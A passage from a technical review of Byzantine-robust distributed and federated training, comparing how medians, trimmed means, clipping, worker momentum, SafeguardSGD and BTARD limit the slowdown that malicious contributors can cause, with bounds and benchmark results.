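- for the trimmed mean, δ/√k + 1/√(nk)

The first part of the distance shrinks by the same factor each round with or without attackers. In this bound, attackers affect only the second part, which remains however long training runs. The term δ/√k has the same form as the bias calculated above because a contributor's noise falls as 1/√k. Yin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the first two terms.

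The median's extra 1/k term comes from skewed gradients and stops mattering once each contributor has at least about as many examples as there are contributors. The trimmed mean needs thinner-tailed noise than the median does. It also requires organisers to choose a trimming share at least as large as δ, whereas they can use the median without knowing δ.

The guarantee is weaker for non-convex losses, which include those of neural networks. After 2L(F₀ − F*)/Δ² rounds, where F₀ is the starting loss and F* is the lowest possible loss, at least one of the models visited has a gradient no larger than √2·Δ.

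When the gradient is small, the model may be nearly trained, or it may be at a saddle point, where the loss is flat but still falls in some directions. Ordinary training tends to move away from saddle points. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows that attackers can cancel the small gradients nearby and create a false minimum far from any real one. Its remedy, ByzantinePGD, repeatedly moves the model by a random amount large enough to escape. The paper also proves that if a method's only information about the gradient may be wrong by Δ, the method can't guarantee a gradient below Δ/2.

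### The price of many parameters

With d parameters, the second paper's error floors for the gradient become

- for the median, δ√d/√k + d/√(nk) + √d/k
- for the trimmed mean, δd/√k + d/√(nk)

The √d in the median's first term is expected, because a bias of 0.39σ in every parameter gives the whole gradient a bias of 0.39σ√d. The same reasoning gives √d for the trimmed mean, so the larger factor in its bound probably comes more from the method of proof than from how the rule behaves.

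Allen-Zhu and colleagues converted these floors into the number of single-example gradients that each contributor must compute to reach a gradient of size G. Up to constants and logarithms, the totals are

- for the median, δ²d/G⁴ + d²/(nG⁴) + √d/G³
- for the trimmed mean, δ²d²/G⁴ + d²/(nG⁴)

The computation formulas follow from the floors. To bring the first term of the median's floor, δ√d/√k, down to a target gradient G, each contributor needs k = δ²d/G² examples per round for about 1/G² rounds, or about δ²d/G⁴ examples in total. Halving G therefore takes about 16 times as much computation, and doubling the attackers' share, δ, makes this term four times as large.

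For the trimmed mean, dividing the total by its value without attackers (δ = 0) gives a slowdown of 1 + δ²n, which is about 2 for 10 attackers among 100 contributors and 3.8 for 12 among 51. For the median, the same ratio is almost exactly 1 in any large model, but only because the bound is already enormous without attackers, at d²/n. These are ratios of worst-case limits, so real runs could behave quite differently.

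The median's proof doesn't cover a neural network of ordinary size anyway. It requires

δ + √(d · log(…)/(n(1 − δ))) + 0.47S/√k < 1/2

where S measures skewness and the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. For the middle term alone to stay below one half, the number of honest contributors must be more than four times the number of parameters. A model with a million parameters would need over four million of them. The theorem explains why the median works on small statistical problems, but whether it works on a network has to be found out by experiment.

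In their main test, which was mild, Yin and colleagues trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 40 contributors, 2 of whom had swapped their labels (0 for 9, 1 for 8 and so on). With plain averaging, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 per cent, while the median reached 87.2 and the trimmed mean 86.9.

### Failing with no attacker present

The median can also be wrong when every contributor is honest. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, an odd number of contributors each report +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, and the average of many reports comes close to it. The median is unbiased, but it is always +1 or −1, so adding contributors doesn't reduce its error.

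Skewed gradients cause a bias. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on data in which half the pictures belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. Gradients from the same class resemble one another, so the median, the geometric median (the vector with the smallest total distance to all the updates) and Krum favored the two largest classes. The model learned only those two of the ten classes. A rare class can produce large gradients that matter to the average, but a rule that selects a middle value treats them as outliers.

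Their other skewed example, whose mean is 1.5 and median about 1.26, doesn't contradict the guarantee of Yin and colleagues, which assumes bounded skewness. The example's rare large values are so extreme that its skewness is infinite. When skewness is finite, larger batches help considerably because the gap between median and mean shrinks in proportion to 1/k, faster than the noise, which shrinks as 1/√k.

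Larger batches can't close the gap between the median and the mean when it comes from contributors holding different data. If three of five contributors have a gradient of 0 and the other two a gradient of 1, the mean is 0.4 but the median is 0. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) shows that training with the median stops at such a point, even though the average loss could still fall. The paper proposes adding random noise to the gradients before taking the median. With enough noise, the expected median approaches the mean. But the bias that attackers can cause is a multiple of the noise, so adding noise also lets attackers cause more bias.

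### The comparison by Allen-Zhu and colleagues

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10 with 10 contributors, 4 of them attackers. Each contributor computed its gradients from 10 pictures at a time. Every run lasted 140 epochs, and they reported the best test accuracy from three starting learning rates. Training with only the six honest contributors' gradients gave 91.7 per cent accuracy.

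The comparison included reversed gradients, gradients from 1,000 steps earlier, and ALIE (the paper's "variance attack") with false values 0.3 standard deviations from the mean. In the label-flipping attack, the attackers computed proper gradients on wrongly labelled pictures. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Plain average | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum | Krum, 3 attackers | Zeno |
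|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIE | not given | 21.4 | 22.0 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 33.4 |
| Sign flipping | 81.4 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 57.0 | 70.9 | 22.4 |
| Label flipping | about 92 | 31.9 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Delayed gradients | about 91.5 | 29.4 | 74.4 | 61.8 | 79.3 | 77.3 |

The plain-average figures for label flipping and delayed gradients come from SafeguardSGD, which detected none of the attackers in those two tests and so averaged all ten gradients. Krum has an extra column because 4 attackers out of 10 is more than it is designed to handle.

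None of the older defences beat the plain average in the three tests that give a figure for it. Krum and this version of the geometric median each pick a single gradient out of ten, so each update is as noisy as one contributor's gradient from ten pictures. Zeno failed to identify the gradients that came from flipped labels and in effect averaged six contributors at random, which did almost no harm.

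The coordinate-wise median did worst in almost every row, even where the attack was nearly harmless. The bias calculation alone can't explain this. When noise dominates, the median of six unaltered gradients and four reversed ones should on average leave about a fifth of the step, the same as the plain average, yet the median scored 22.0 per cent and the plain average 81.4. Gradients from only 10 pictures are probably far from normally distributed, and the median may well have failed for that reason alone. A run with the median and no attackers would have settled this, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

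The sign-flipping attack did more damage under some rules when the attackers shrank their reversed gradients to 0.6 of normal length. Accuracy fell from 57.0 to 12.5 per cent under Krum and from 59.7 to 23.1 per cent under the geometric median. As with inner-product manipulation, rules based on distances are more likely to choose a shorter false vector. Under Zeno, however, accuracy rose from 22.4 to 74.5 per cent.

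On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, training on honest gradients alone gave 68.0 per cent accuracy. The median never got above 6.6 per cent under the four attacks in the table. Krum and the geometric median reached about 52 per cent under label flipping but only about 10 per cent under sign flipping. The plain average reached 38.3 per cent under sign flipping.

### How the 2025 benchmark compares

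Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on MNIST. The table gives each rule's average accuracy, in per cent, across the attacks that tamper with updates, when contributors sent one gradient per round. The last row gives the average accuracy across all their defences without an attack.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, different data | MNIST, similar data | MNIST, different data |
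|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.4 | 51.1 | 71.2 | 47.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 71.4 | 61.0 | 91.9 | 52.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 62.6 | 56.1 | 72.6 | 39.8 |
| Geometric median | 66.7 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 45.3 |
| Krum | 65.8 | 43.9 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Bulyan | 64.5 | 43.3 | 69.8 | 44.6 |
| No attack | 74.7 | 63.0 | 96.9 | 93.7 |

The median did worst in the earlier comparison but is now among the best defences overall. With similar data, it clearly beats Krum and the geometric median.

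The settings were much easier for the median. On CIFAR-10, 4 of 20 contributors were attackers instead of 4 of 10, which lowers the median's greatest possible bias from 0.95σ to about 0.31σ. Each gradient was averaged over 64 images instead of 10, so its noise should be about 2.5 times smaller. Together these changes lower the median's worst-case floor almost eightfold, assuming gradients from single images are equally noisy in both set-ups. Larger batches should also make the gradients less skewed. The networks and optimisers differed too, and no experiment separates these effects.

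According to the bias calculation, the trimmed mean should do only slightly worse than the median. On MNIST, however, it barely beats the plain average when participants' data are similar and does worse than the average when they differ. Trimming a smaller share than δ could explain the weak result on similar data, because some extreme values would then stay in the average. Zhang and colleagues give the share they trimmed only in their published code.

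Some of the earlier findings held up. Label flipping was again mild, lowering average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.7 to 72.8 per cent when participants had similar data. Sign flipping was again damaging, with accuracy averaging 57.8 per cent across all the defences. But that figure includes plain averaging with no defence, as well as defences built mainly against backdoors, so it is weak evidence of how well the median resists sign flipping.

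ALIE's strength depended on tuning and on how often contributors reported. Zhang and colleagues attribute its weak effect on CIFAR-10 to the small shift its formula produces, which they say needs adjusting by hand. On MNIST with similar data across contributors, average accuracy under ALIE was 88.7 per cent when contributors sent one gradient per round, but 53.1 per cent when they trained for several steps before sending an update.

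Differences in data had an even larger effect on some attacks. MinMax sends a false update as far as possible from the honest average, but no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. Different data spreads the honest updates further apart, which lets MinMax send a more distant false update. On MNIST, average accuracy under MinMax was 87.2 per cent with similar data and 27.6 per cent with different data.

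Letting contributors train for several steps before reporting removed much of this weakness on CIFAR-10. With different data, the median's average rose from 61.0 to 71.0 per cent and Bulyan's from 43.3 to 71.4. But those runs also gave each contributor about three times as much training in total, so part of the gain may come from the extra training rather than better security.

Two defences held up better than any in the table when contributors had similar data. FLTrust, which compares each update with a gradient the server computes on its own clean data, averaged 75.4 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. DnC, which finds the direction in which updates vary most and drops those furthest along it, averaged 75.2 per cent. In a separate MNIST test, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of attackers from 5 to 24 among 50 contributors. Accuracy fell by about 1 per cent with FLTrust and DnC, and by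 about 35 per cent with Krum.

### From accuracy to steps

Final accuracy is a poor guide to slowdown when the learning rate follows a fixed schedule. Allen-Zhu and colleagues divided the learning rate by ten at epoch 80 and again at epoch 110, so the whole run is equivalent to about 83 epochs at the starting rate (80, plus 3, plus 0.3). If an attack shortens every step to a fifth, the model moves only as far in the whole run as it would in the first 17 epochs without an attack. The low learning rate late in the run then nearly stops its progress, and its final accuracy can look like an error floor even though the model would have kept improving with a higher learning rate.

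A run can also catch up before the end, so one with good final accuracy may still have been delayed. Allen-Zhu and colleagues plot accuracy over time, but their table lists only the best value from each setting.

The choice of learning rate can hide slowdown too. Zhang and colleagues had to lower the learning rate for some defences when data differed, because strict filtering made training converge slowly. The final accuracies don't show how many extra steps this took.

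The median, Krum, Bulyan and similar rules also take longer to compute than a plain average, 15 to 53 times as long in Zhang and colleagues' MNIST timings. If averaging takes a thousandth of each training step, switching to a rule that takes 50 times as long makes the step about 5 per cent longer. If averaging takes a tenth, the step becomes almost six times as long.

Extending an attacked run at a constant learning rate would help show whether it is slow or stuck. If the loss levels off, then falls again when every contributor uses a larger batch, noise was keeping it from falling further.

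## How much slowdown do clipping and momentum still allow?

Unlike the median and the trimmed mean, clipping keeps every update in the average. It limits the length of each update to a threshold τ, so f attackers among n contributors can move the average by at most fτ/n per step. With 10 attackers among 100 contributors, that is a tenth of τ. This limit holds for any attack, but how much it helps depends on τ.

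### Choosing the threshold

In the example with five contributors, the honest ones send 0.6, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.05, and the attacker sends −9.2. The table shows the average of all five after clipping.

| Threshold τ | Average after clipping |
|---|---|
| 10 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |

A high clipping threshold τ lets through enough of the false value to reverse the step, while a low one keeps the direction right but clips the honest values too. At τ = 0.1, every value becomes 0.1 or −0.1, so the server is in effect only counting signs. A higher learning rate can restore the size of the step, but the model then settles where there are as many positive values as negative ones, so their median is zero.

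Very strong clipping therefore handles skewed noise badly, as the median does. In the majority-vote example, where contributors measure a component as 50 a tenth of the time and as −1 otherwise, the clipped average has the wrong sign for any threshold τ below 9, even without attackers. If 5 per cent of contributors are attackers who send −τ, the sign is right only for thresholds between about 19 and 78, and if 10 per cent are attackers, no threshold gives the right sign.

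Symmetric noise also causes difficulty. If the noise in each update is ten times as long as the true gradient, honest updates are about that long too, so τ must be about ten times the gradient's length to leave them intact. If a tenth of the contributors then send updates of length τ directly against the gradient, they slightly outweigh everyone else.

### Clipping around the previous result

Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2021, limits how far an update may lie from a reference point v. This is normally the aggregate from the previous step. The server does the following:

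1. It subtracts v from each update x_i.
2. It shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ.
3. It averages the n differences and adds the result to v.

As a formula, this is

v_new = v + (1/n) · Σ (x_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖x_i − v‖)

Suppose the previous aggregate was 1.1 and τ is 0.5. The honest values differ from 1.1 by −0.5, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and clipping shrinks the attacker's difference from −10.3 to −0.5. The five differences average −0.14, so the new aggregate is 0.96. This is much closer to the honest average of 1.05 than clipping from zero gets at any threshold in the table.

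The improvement depends on the reference point. With v = 0 and the same τ, one pass gives only 0.30. The server can repeat the procedure, using each result as the next reference, but needs five passes to reach 0.90. One pass can't move the aggregate by more than τ, so a low τ makes the aggregate slow to follow a changing gradient.

The bound proved by Karimireddy and colleagues shows the same dependence on the fraction of attackers, δ. In that bound, each pass multiplies the squared error left over from a bad reference by 9.7δ. A pass therefore leaves about a tenth of the squared error when 1 per cent of participants are attackers, and 97 per cent of it when 10 per cent are, which is the largest fraction the guarantee covers.

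The proof also suggests how to set τ. Let ρ be the typical distance between two honest updates. If the reference is good, clipping at τ shifts the honest average by up to about ρ²/τ, because it cuts rare large updates, and attackers can shift the result by about δτ. The two errors are equal when τ = ρ/√δ, which is about 3ρ when 10 of 100 participants are attackers and 10ρ when one is.

After enough passes, the squared error is at most 4000δρ². With 10 per cent attackers, this bound allows the aggregate to be up to 20ρ away from the honest average, which is too loose to predict the actual error. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constant. They also prove that every aggregation rule has a worst case with a squared error of order δρ², so a better rule could lower the constant but could not make the worst-case error grow more slowly with δ.

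### Small pushes in the same direction

Centred clipping stores the last aggregate but keeps no record of what each participant sent. It is therefore covered by the theorem that rules without such a record can't reach the minimum, however long they run. The proof constructs two runs that such a rule can't distinguish.

A simplified version has 100 contributors and one parameter. In one run, all the contributors are honest, and each sends a gradient of −10 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is −1, so the parameter should go up. In the other run, the true gradient is 0, and 90 honest contributors send 0 while 10 attackers send −10. In both runs, the server receives about 90 zeros and 10 values of −10 at every step. A rule that looks only at the values must treat both runs alike, so it makes the same mistake at every step of one of them. A server that recorded who sent each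 value could soon tell the runs apart, because the −10s come from different contributors each time in the honest run and always from the same 10 in the attacked one.

The formal theorem requires more attackers than this example suggests. For a run of t steps, it requires at least 4(1 + log t), which is about 41 for 10,000 steps. With ten attackers, it covers only the first four steps.

Experiments show the effect with smaller groups, and "a little is enough" (ALIE) reduced accuracy under rules including centred clipping without momentum. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, confirmed that the damage comes from the persistence of the false shift. When they ran ALIE against a trimmed mean but reversed the shift's direction at every other step, without changing its size, training converged normally.

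### Worker momentum

With worker momentum, each contributor sends a running average of its gradients:

m_t = (1 − β) · g_t + β · m_{t−1}

Here g_t is its latest gradient, and β sets how many recent gradients the average covers, roughly ten at β = 0.9 and a hundred at β = 0.99. Random errors partly cancel in the average, but a push that is always in the same direction doesn't.

If the noise is independent from step to step, momentum with coefficient β reduces its variance by a factor of (1 + β)/(1 − β). The spread of honest updates shrinks to 23 per cent of its original size with β = 0.9 and to 7 per cent with β = 0.99. Attackers who hide within that spread must shrink their false updates to match. With 12 attackers among 51 participants and median aggregation, the error floor drops from 0.39σ to about 0.09σ or 0.03σ. Batches 19 or 199 times as large would have the same effect, but momentum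 needs no extra gradients.

The table shows the calculated fraction of the normal step that remains when momentum is combined with clipping. In the calculation, a tenth of the contributors are attackers who push straight against the gradient as hard as clipping allows, and the noise in a single gradient is ten times as long as the true gradient. The clipping threshold equals the typical length of an honest update or, for centred clipping, its typical distance from a perfect reference point.

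| | No momentum | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, relative to the gradient | 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Step left when clipping by length | −0.10 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Step left with centred clipping | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Without momentum, centring makes little difference because an honest update is almost entirely noise, so it is about as far from zero as from the true gradient.

Momentum also makes honest contributions out of date. The gradients in the running average are on average 9 steps old with β = 0.9 and 99 steps old with β = 0.99. If the model changes quickly, they were computed for a model that has since changed substantially. Long averages therefore require a low learning rate, and the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues keeps 1 − β proportional to the learning rate.

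### The experiments of 2021

Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 25 contributors, each computing gradients from batches of 32 images. They tested sign flipping, label flipping, ALIE and inner-product manipulation (IPM) against five aggregation rules, with the momentum parameter β set to 0, 0.9 and 0.99. Momentum generally made training faster and more accurate under every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and under ALIE and IPM it came very close to a run without attackers. The paper shows these results in graphs and doesn't tabulate accuracies or slowdowns.

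The number of attackers is also unclear. The main text gives 5, or 11 for IPM, while the appendix gives 11 throughout. The appendix lists ALIE's shift as z ≈ 1.06, which fits 11 attackers, since ALIE's formula gives only 0.25 for 5. Either 5 or 11 attackers would be well above the 10 per cent share covered by the guarantee for centred clipping.

These experiments don't show how much of the protection came from clipping, because no attacked run combined momentum with a plain average. That combination might have done well. A plain average held up best in the original tests of ALIE, and 11 attackers using the small version of IPM tested here shorten each of its steps by only about half. Karimireddy and colleagues also report that accuracy hardly changed when they set τ to 0.1, 10 or 1,000. A threshold of 1,000 is probably too high to clip anything, which would mean that momentum with a plain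 average did well too.

Clipping clearly helped in the test on imbalanced digits without attackers. The median and the geometric median learned only the two largest classes and stopped at 75 per cent accuracy. Centred clipping, which shortens the unusual gradients of a rare class but still counts them, was unaffected, as was the trimmed mean.

### From the guarantee to a slowdown factor

For worker momentum with a robust aggregation rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after T steps the average squared gradient is at most about

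√((σ²/T) · (1/n + δ))

leaving out constants and smaller terms. Setting this equal to ε², where ε is the target gradient size, and solving for T gives the number of steps:

T ≈ σ²/(nε⁴) + δσ²/ε⁴

The first term is the amount of training an honest run needs, and attackers add the second. Dividing the total by the first term gives a slowdown factor of about 1 + δn, where δn is the number of attackers. The factor is therefore about 8 with 7 attackers among 16 contributors, and about 11 with 10 attackers among 100 contributors.

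To reach the same ε with 10 attackers among 100, the proof makes the learning rate about 11 times lower, which is why the run needs extra steps. It also makes the running averages about 11 times longer. Both changes are meant to leave less noise for the attackers to hide in. If the organisers can't run any extra steps, the bound on the final gradient is about 1.8 times as large as in an honest run.

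Attackers also limit how much organisers gain by recruiting more contributors. The table shows the formula's estimate of how many times faster a run would be than a single honest contributor, if the proportion of attackers stays the same as more people join.

| Contributors | No attackers | 1% attackers | 10% attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10.0 |

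The speed-up levels off near 1/δ, where δ is the fraction of contributors who are hostile. If a tenth are hostile, growing from 100 to 10,000 contributors makes the run only about a tenth faster. Recruiting still helps if all the newcomers are honest. With ten attackers among 1,000 contributors, the speed-up is 91, ten times the speed-up with ten attackers among 100.

The factor 1 + δn is a ratio of upper bounds, so a real attack may do much less damage. The factor also leaves out the constant from the aggregation rule. With the proven value of 4,000, it would be about 40,000 for 10 attackers among 100. The factor is therefore a guide to how the slowdown may grow, not to its size. It applies when noise limits training speed. Another part of the bound falls as 1/T regardless of the noise or the number of attackers, so attackers matter less in a run with very large batches, which reduce the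 noise.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an error of order δρ² is unavoidable in a single aggregation, and that rules without memory can't avoid the residual loss. They don't prove that every method must take 1 + δn times as long, and methods that keep a record of each contributor and remove attackers have a better bound, with a factor of 1 + δ²n.

Variance reduction can also lower the factor. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, each contributor computes two gradients from the same sample, one on the current model and one on the previous model, and uses the difference to bring its running average up to date, so old gradients distort the average less. The number of steps becomes about σ√(1/n + δ)/ε³, which gives a slowdown factor of √(1 + δn), or 2.8 and 3.3 in the two examples. This method requires twice the computation per step and a stricter assumption about how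 smoothly each sample's gradient changes.

This advantage may not carry over to neural networks. In *Bant*, a 2026 conference paper, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues trained a network to detect an irregular heart rhythm in recordings from five hospitals. A different variance-reduction method failed even without an attack, scoring 0.010 on a measure that combines sensitivity and specificity, while most other methods scored about 0.95. This result covers only one method on one task.

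### Attacks adapted to centred clipping

Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack that exploits two weaknesses of centred clipping. Attackers can predict the reference point, and clipping limits how far an update lies from that point but not in which direction. Momentum makes the prediction easier because it keeps the aggregate from changing much between steps.

In the paper's tests, 5 of 25 contributors were attackers and all contributors had similar data. With momentum set at β = 0.99, accuracy under centred clipping fell by nearly 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 40 per cent on CIFAR-100, although the paper's abstract puts the largest fall at 33 per cent. On Fashion-MNIST it fell by only 5 to 7 per cent, but training also converged significantly more slowly. The older attacks could not reliably stop training on the CIFAR datasets at this level of momentum, so the close match to an honest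 run in 2021 was partly due to the choice of attacks.

These experiments also contradict the claim that any clipping threshold works. When workers held different data, training on CIFAR-10 with τ = 0.1 and strong momentum failed to converge even without attackers. Özfatura and colleagues suggest that the small threshold and the small weight on each new gradient together slow learning too much.

The proposed repair sorts contributors into small groups and clips each group's average around a reference that changes from one group to the next, which makes the reference harder to predict. With β = 0.9, accuracy came close to that of a run without attackers. But the test used an attack that targeted the original centred clipping, so the result doesn't show how well the repair would work against attackers who had studied it.

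### Thresholds that follow the updates

A fixed clipping threshold can't suit a whole run, because gradients change in length. *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves that if updates are clipped at any fixed length before a robust rule is applied, the rule's guarantee no longer holds. When all honest updates are identical, a robust rule must return exactly that update, but if the update is longer than the threshold, clipping shortens it and the rule returns the shortened version.

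In tests with ten honest contributors, three attackers and data that differed greatly between contributors, clipping at a fixed length of 2 worked well against sign flipping on MNIST but failed completely against label flipping.

Their alternative, adaptive robust clipping, sets a new threshold at each step. The server ranks the updates by length and shortens the longest k to the length of the next longest, where k is 2δ(n − f) rounded down. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, it shortens the 18 longest updates to the length of the nineteenth. After clipping, no attacker's update is longer than the longest honest one. A robust rule such as the trimmed mean then combines the updates. In the worst case, this clipping can triple the error coefficient in the robust rule's guarantee, but Allouah and colleagues found that it consistently improved results, most of all when there were many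 attackers or when participants' data differed greatly.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses a stricter rule that cuts overlong updates to the length of the shortest one received. This leaves large false updates with little influence. But an attacker might exploit the rule by sending a tiny update. Unless another filter removed that update first, it would shrink every update that the server clips.

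Clipping can also protect a run where only some contributors take part in each round, so attackers are occasionally in the majority. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests attackers who behave honestly until they have a majority and then try to push the model back to its starting point. Training converged with clipping, but without it no robust rule withstood this attack, with either variance reduction or momentum. According to the thesis, other attacks could hurt clipped methods more than unclipped ones.

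### What momentum can't average away

Like larger batches, momentum reduces only the noise, so lasting differences between contributors' data still give attackers room to hide.

Let G be the typical distance between one honest contributor's own true gradient and the honest average. Allouah and colleagues give a lower bound for any method, however long it trains. In the simplest case, where these distances don't grow with the gradient, no method can guarantee a squared gradient below

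(1/4) · δ/(1 − 2δ) · G²

This puts the error floor at 0.18G when 10 per cent of contributors are attackers and at 0.43G when 30 per cent are. If the distances grow with the gradient, the floor is higher and fewer attackers can make any guarantee impossible. In one such case, a third of contributors is enough, rather than half. Adaptive robust clipping can get below this floor if the honest gradients are short when training starts, because it limits how long a false update can be.

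Organisers can also reduce the differences between updates before clipping them. "Mixing" replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, and "bucketing" averages small random groups of updates. In the heart-rhythm test by Molodtsov and colleagues, an ALIE attack by 40 per cent of participants lowered centred clipping's score from 0.949 to 0.530. Under the same attack, the score was 0.876 with mixing and 0.870 with bucketing.

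Considerable damage remained on a second measure, the F1 score, which penalises false alarms more heavily. The score fell from 0.808 to 0.594 with mixing and from 0.790 to 0.587 with bucketing. It fell only from 0.830 to 0.770 with Molodtsov and colleagues' own method, which weights contributors by how much their updates reduce the loss on trusted data. That method needed just 100 trusted recordings, which they took from a public collection.

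## Does catching and banning attackers end the slowdown?

Medians, clipping and momentum weaken attackers but leave them in the run, so they can attack again at every step. Two methods try to remove them. SafeguardSGD, by Allen-Zhu and colleagues, looks for contributors whose gradients, summed over many steps, look unusual. BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), by Gorbunov and colleagues, has contributors redo a random sample of one another's work and bans anyone whose result doesn't match.

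### Adding up each contributor's gradients

SafeguardSGD needs a trusted server. At each step, the server does the following:

1. It adds each contributor's new gradient to two running totals for that contributor, one over a short window of steps and one over a longer window.
2. For each window, it finds a contributor whose total lies within a set threshold of more than half of the others, and treats that total as the median.
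3. It permanently removes anyone whose total is more than twice the threshold away from the median in either window.
4. It updates the model with a plain average of the remaining contributors' gradients.

The threshold grows as √T, where T is the window length, and so does the accumulated noise from honest participants. The effect of a steady push grows as T, so it must eventually cross the threshold.

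In the test against "a little is enough" (ALIE), 4 of 10 contributors sent values 0.3 standard deviations (σ) from the mean. After T steps, the totals of two honest contributors should be about √(2T) · σ apart, and an attacker's total should be about √(T + 0.09T²) · σ from an honest one. At step 100, the second distance should be about 2.2 times the first. Allen-Zhu and colleagues measured distances of 5.3 to 6.3 between honest contributors and at least 12.5 between an honest contributor and an attacker, a ratio of 2.0 to 2.4. The server had removed all four attackers by step 150, and the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 matched the 91.7 per cent of a run with only honest gradients.

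Without the windows, attackers could save up their permitted deviation. An earlier method for convex losses added up gradients from the start of the run, so attackers could behave honestly for many epochs and then use the whole run's permitted deviation in five. The attackers who multiplied their gradients by −5 escaped that method this way.

One window is enough to prove that the gradient becomes small, and the second, longer window is used to prove that the model also escapes saddle points. In the experiments, the windows lasted one epoch and six epochs, and a simpler version with a single three-epoch window usually did almost as well.

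### What an attacker can do below the threshold

An attacker who wants to stay in the run can push its total by about √T over a window, measured in units of the noise. Attackers who make up a share δ of the contributors can therefore shift the total of the averaged gradients by about δ√T. Honest noise shifts it by about √(T/n). Adding the squares gives T(δ² + 1/n), compared with T/n when nobody attacks, so the slowdown factor is about

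1 + δ²n

The proof by Allen-Zhu and colleagues gives the same dependence if we ignore constants and logarithms. The factor is 4.1 with 7 attackers among 16 contributors and 2 with 10 among 100. For worker momentum, the factor 1 + δn was 8 in the first case and 11 in the second.

Since δ²n equals f²/n, the formula predicts that a run with fewer than √n attackers loses less than half its speed. Recruiting more contributors also keeps increasing the speed for longer. If a tenth of the contributors are always hostile, the speed-up over a single honest contributor levels off near 100, compared with 10 under momentum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues note that no method can improve on the δ² term for convex losses.

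The guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are attackers, that honest contributors all sample the same data, and that identities stay fixed. It also assumes that no honest gradient is ever more than a certain distance from the true one, or at least that large deviations are extremely rare. Gorbunov and colleagues call this assumption too restrictive and point out that the noise in training BERT, a language model from 2018, has heavy tails. In such a run, one very large gradient could push an honest contributor's total over the threshold.

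Memory is also a practical limit. With 50 contributors and a billion-parameter model, storing two model-sized totals per contributor takes about 400 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

The most effective attack on SafeguardSGD reversed the gradient and shrank it to 0.6 of its normal length. It escaped detection and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy from 68.0 to 60.0 per cent. At 0.7 of normal length, the server caught anywhere from none to all four attackers, depending on chance, and CIFAR-10 accuracy recovered. In three CIFAR-100 runs at that length, the two-window version caught two attackers each time, while the single-window version caught one attacker in one run and none in the other two.

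Shrinking a reversed gradient helps an attacker avoid removal because the attacker's total drifts more slowly and is less noisy. With less noise, the total at first lies closer to the honest totals than they do to one another. Suppose the server removes any participant whose total is more than 1.5 times the typical distance from the median total. If the true gradient stays constant, a reversed gradient at 0.6 of its length has a calculated time to cross that threshold about twice as long as one at full length. Real gradients change direction and shrink, which may be why the attackers never crossed it.

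The attack probably delays training on CIFAR-10 considerably, even though the loss is small. It shrinks the step to 0.36 of its normal size. If noise limits the speed of training, the run then needs about 5.7 times as many steps as one with ten honest contributors, even after the organisers raise the learning rate to compensate. The formula gives a factor of only 2.6 for 4 attackers among 10, but it leaves out constants, so real attacks can cause a longer delay.

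### Redoing one another's work

BTARD doesn't need a trusted server. It uses butterfly all-reduce, so each peer combines one slice of the gradients. It also relies on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Any change to the data changes the hash, so a peer that has published the hash of its gradient can't later pretend to have sent a different one. One step works like this:

1. A public random seed tells each peer which training examples to use. The peer computes its gradient and publishes a hash of every slice.
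2. The peers exchange slices. Each combines the copies of its own slice by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to the others.
3. The peers jointly draw a random number. Each first publishes the hash of a secret random string, and they reveal the strings only when all the hashes are in, so nobody can choose a string to influence the draw.
4. The random number selects m validators and m peers for them to check. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own.
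5. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the target, and all the peers repeat the calculation. They ban the target if the accusation is true and the accuser if it is false.

The last rule stops attackers from slowing the run with endless false accusations, since each one costs them an identity.

A peer might also compute its gradient properly but falsify the slice it combines. Checking the slice directly would mean sending everybody's gradients to everybody, so BTARD uses a property of centred clipping instead. Once the procedure settles on a result, the clipped differences between that result and the peers' slices add up to zero. Each peer publishes one number, the inner product of its clipped difference with a random direction, and these numbers must also add up to zero. Attackers can lie about their numbers to cover for one another, but a validator who checks one of these attackers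 will find the lie. If more than half of the peers report that a combined slice is unusually far from their own, everyone recalculates it.

These checks add little traffic because the amount of extra data depends on the number of peers, not the size of the model.

### Why the total damage is finite

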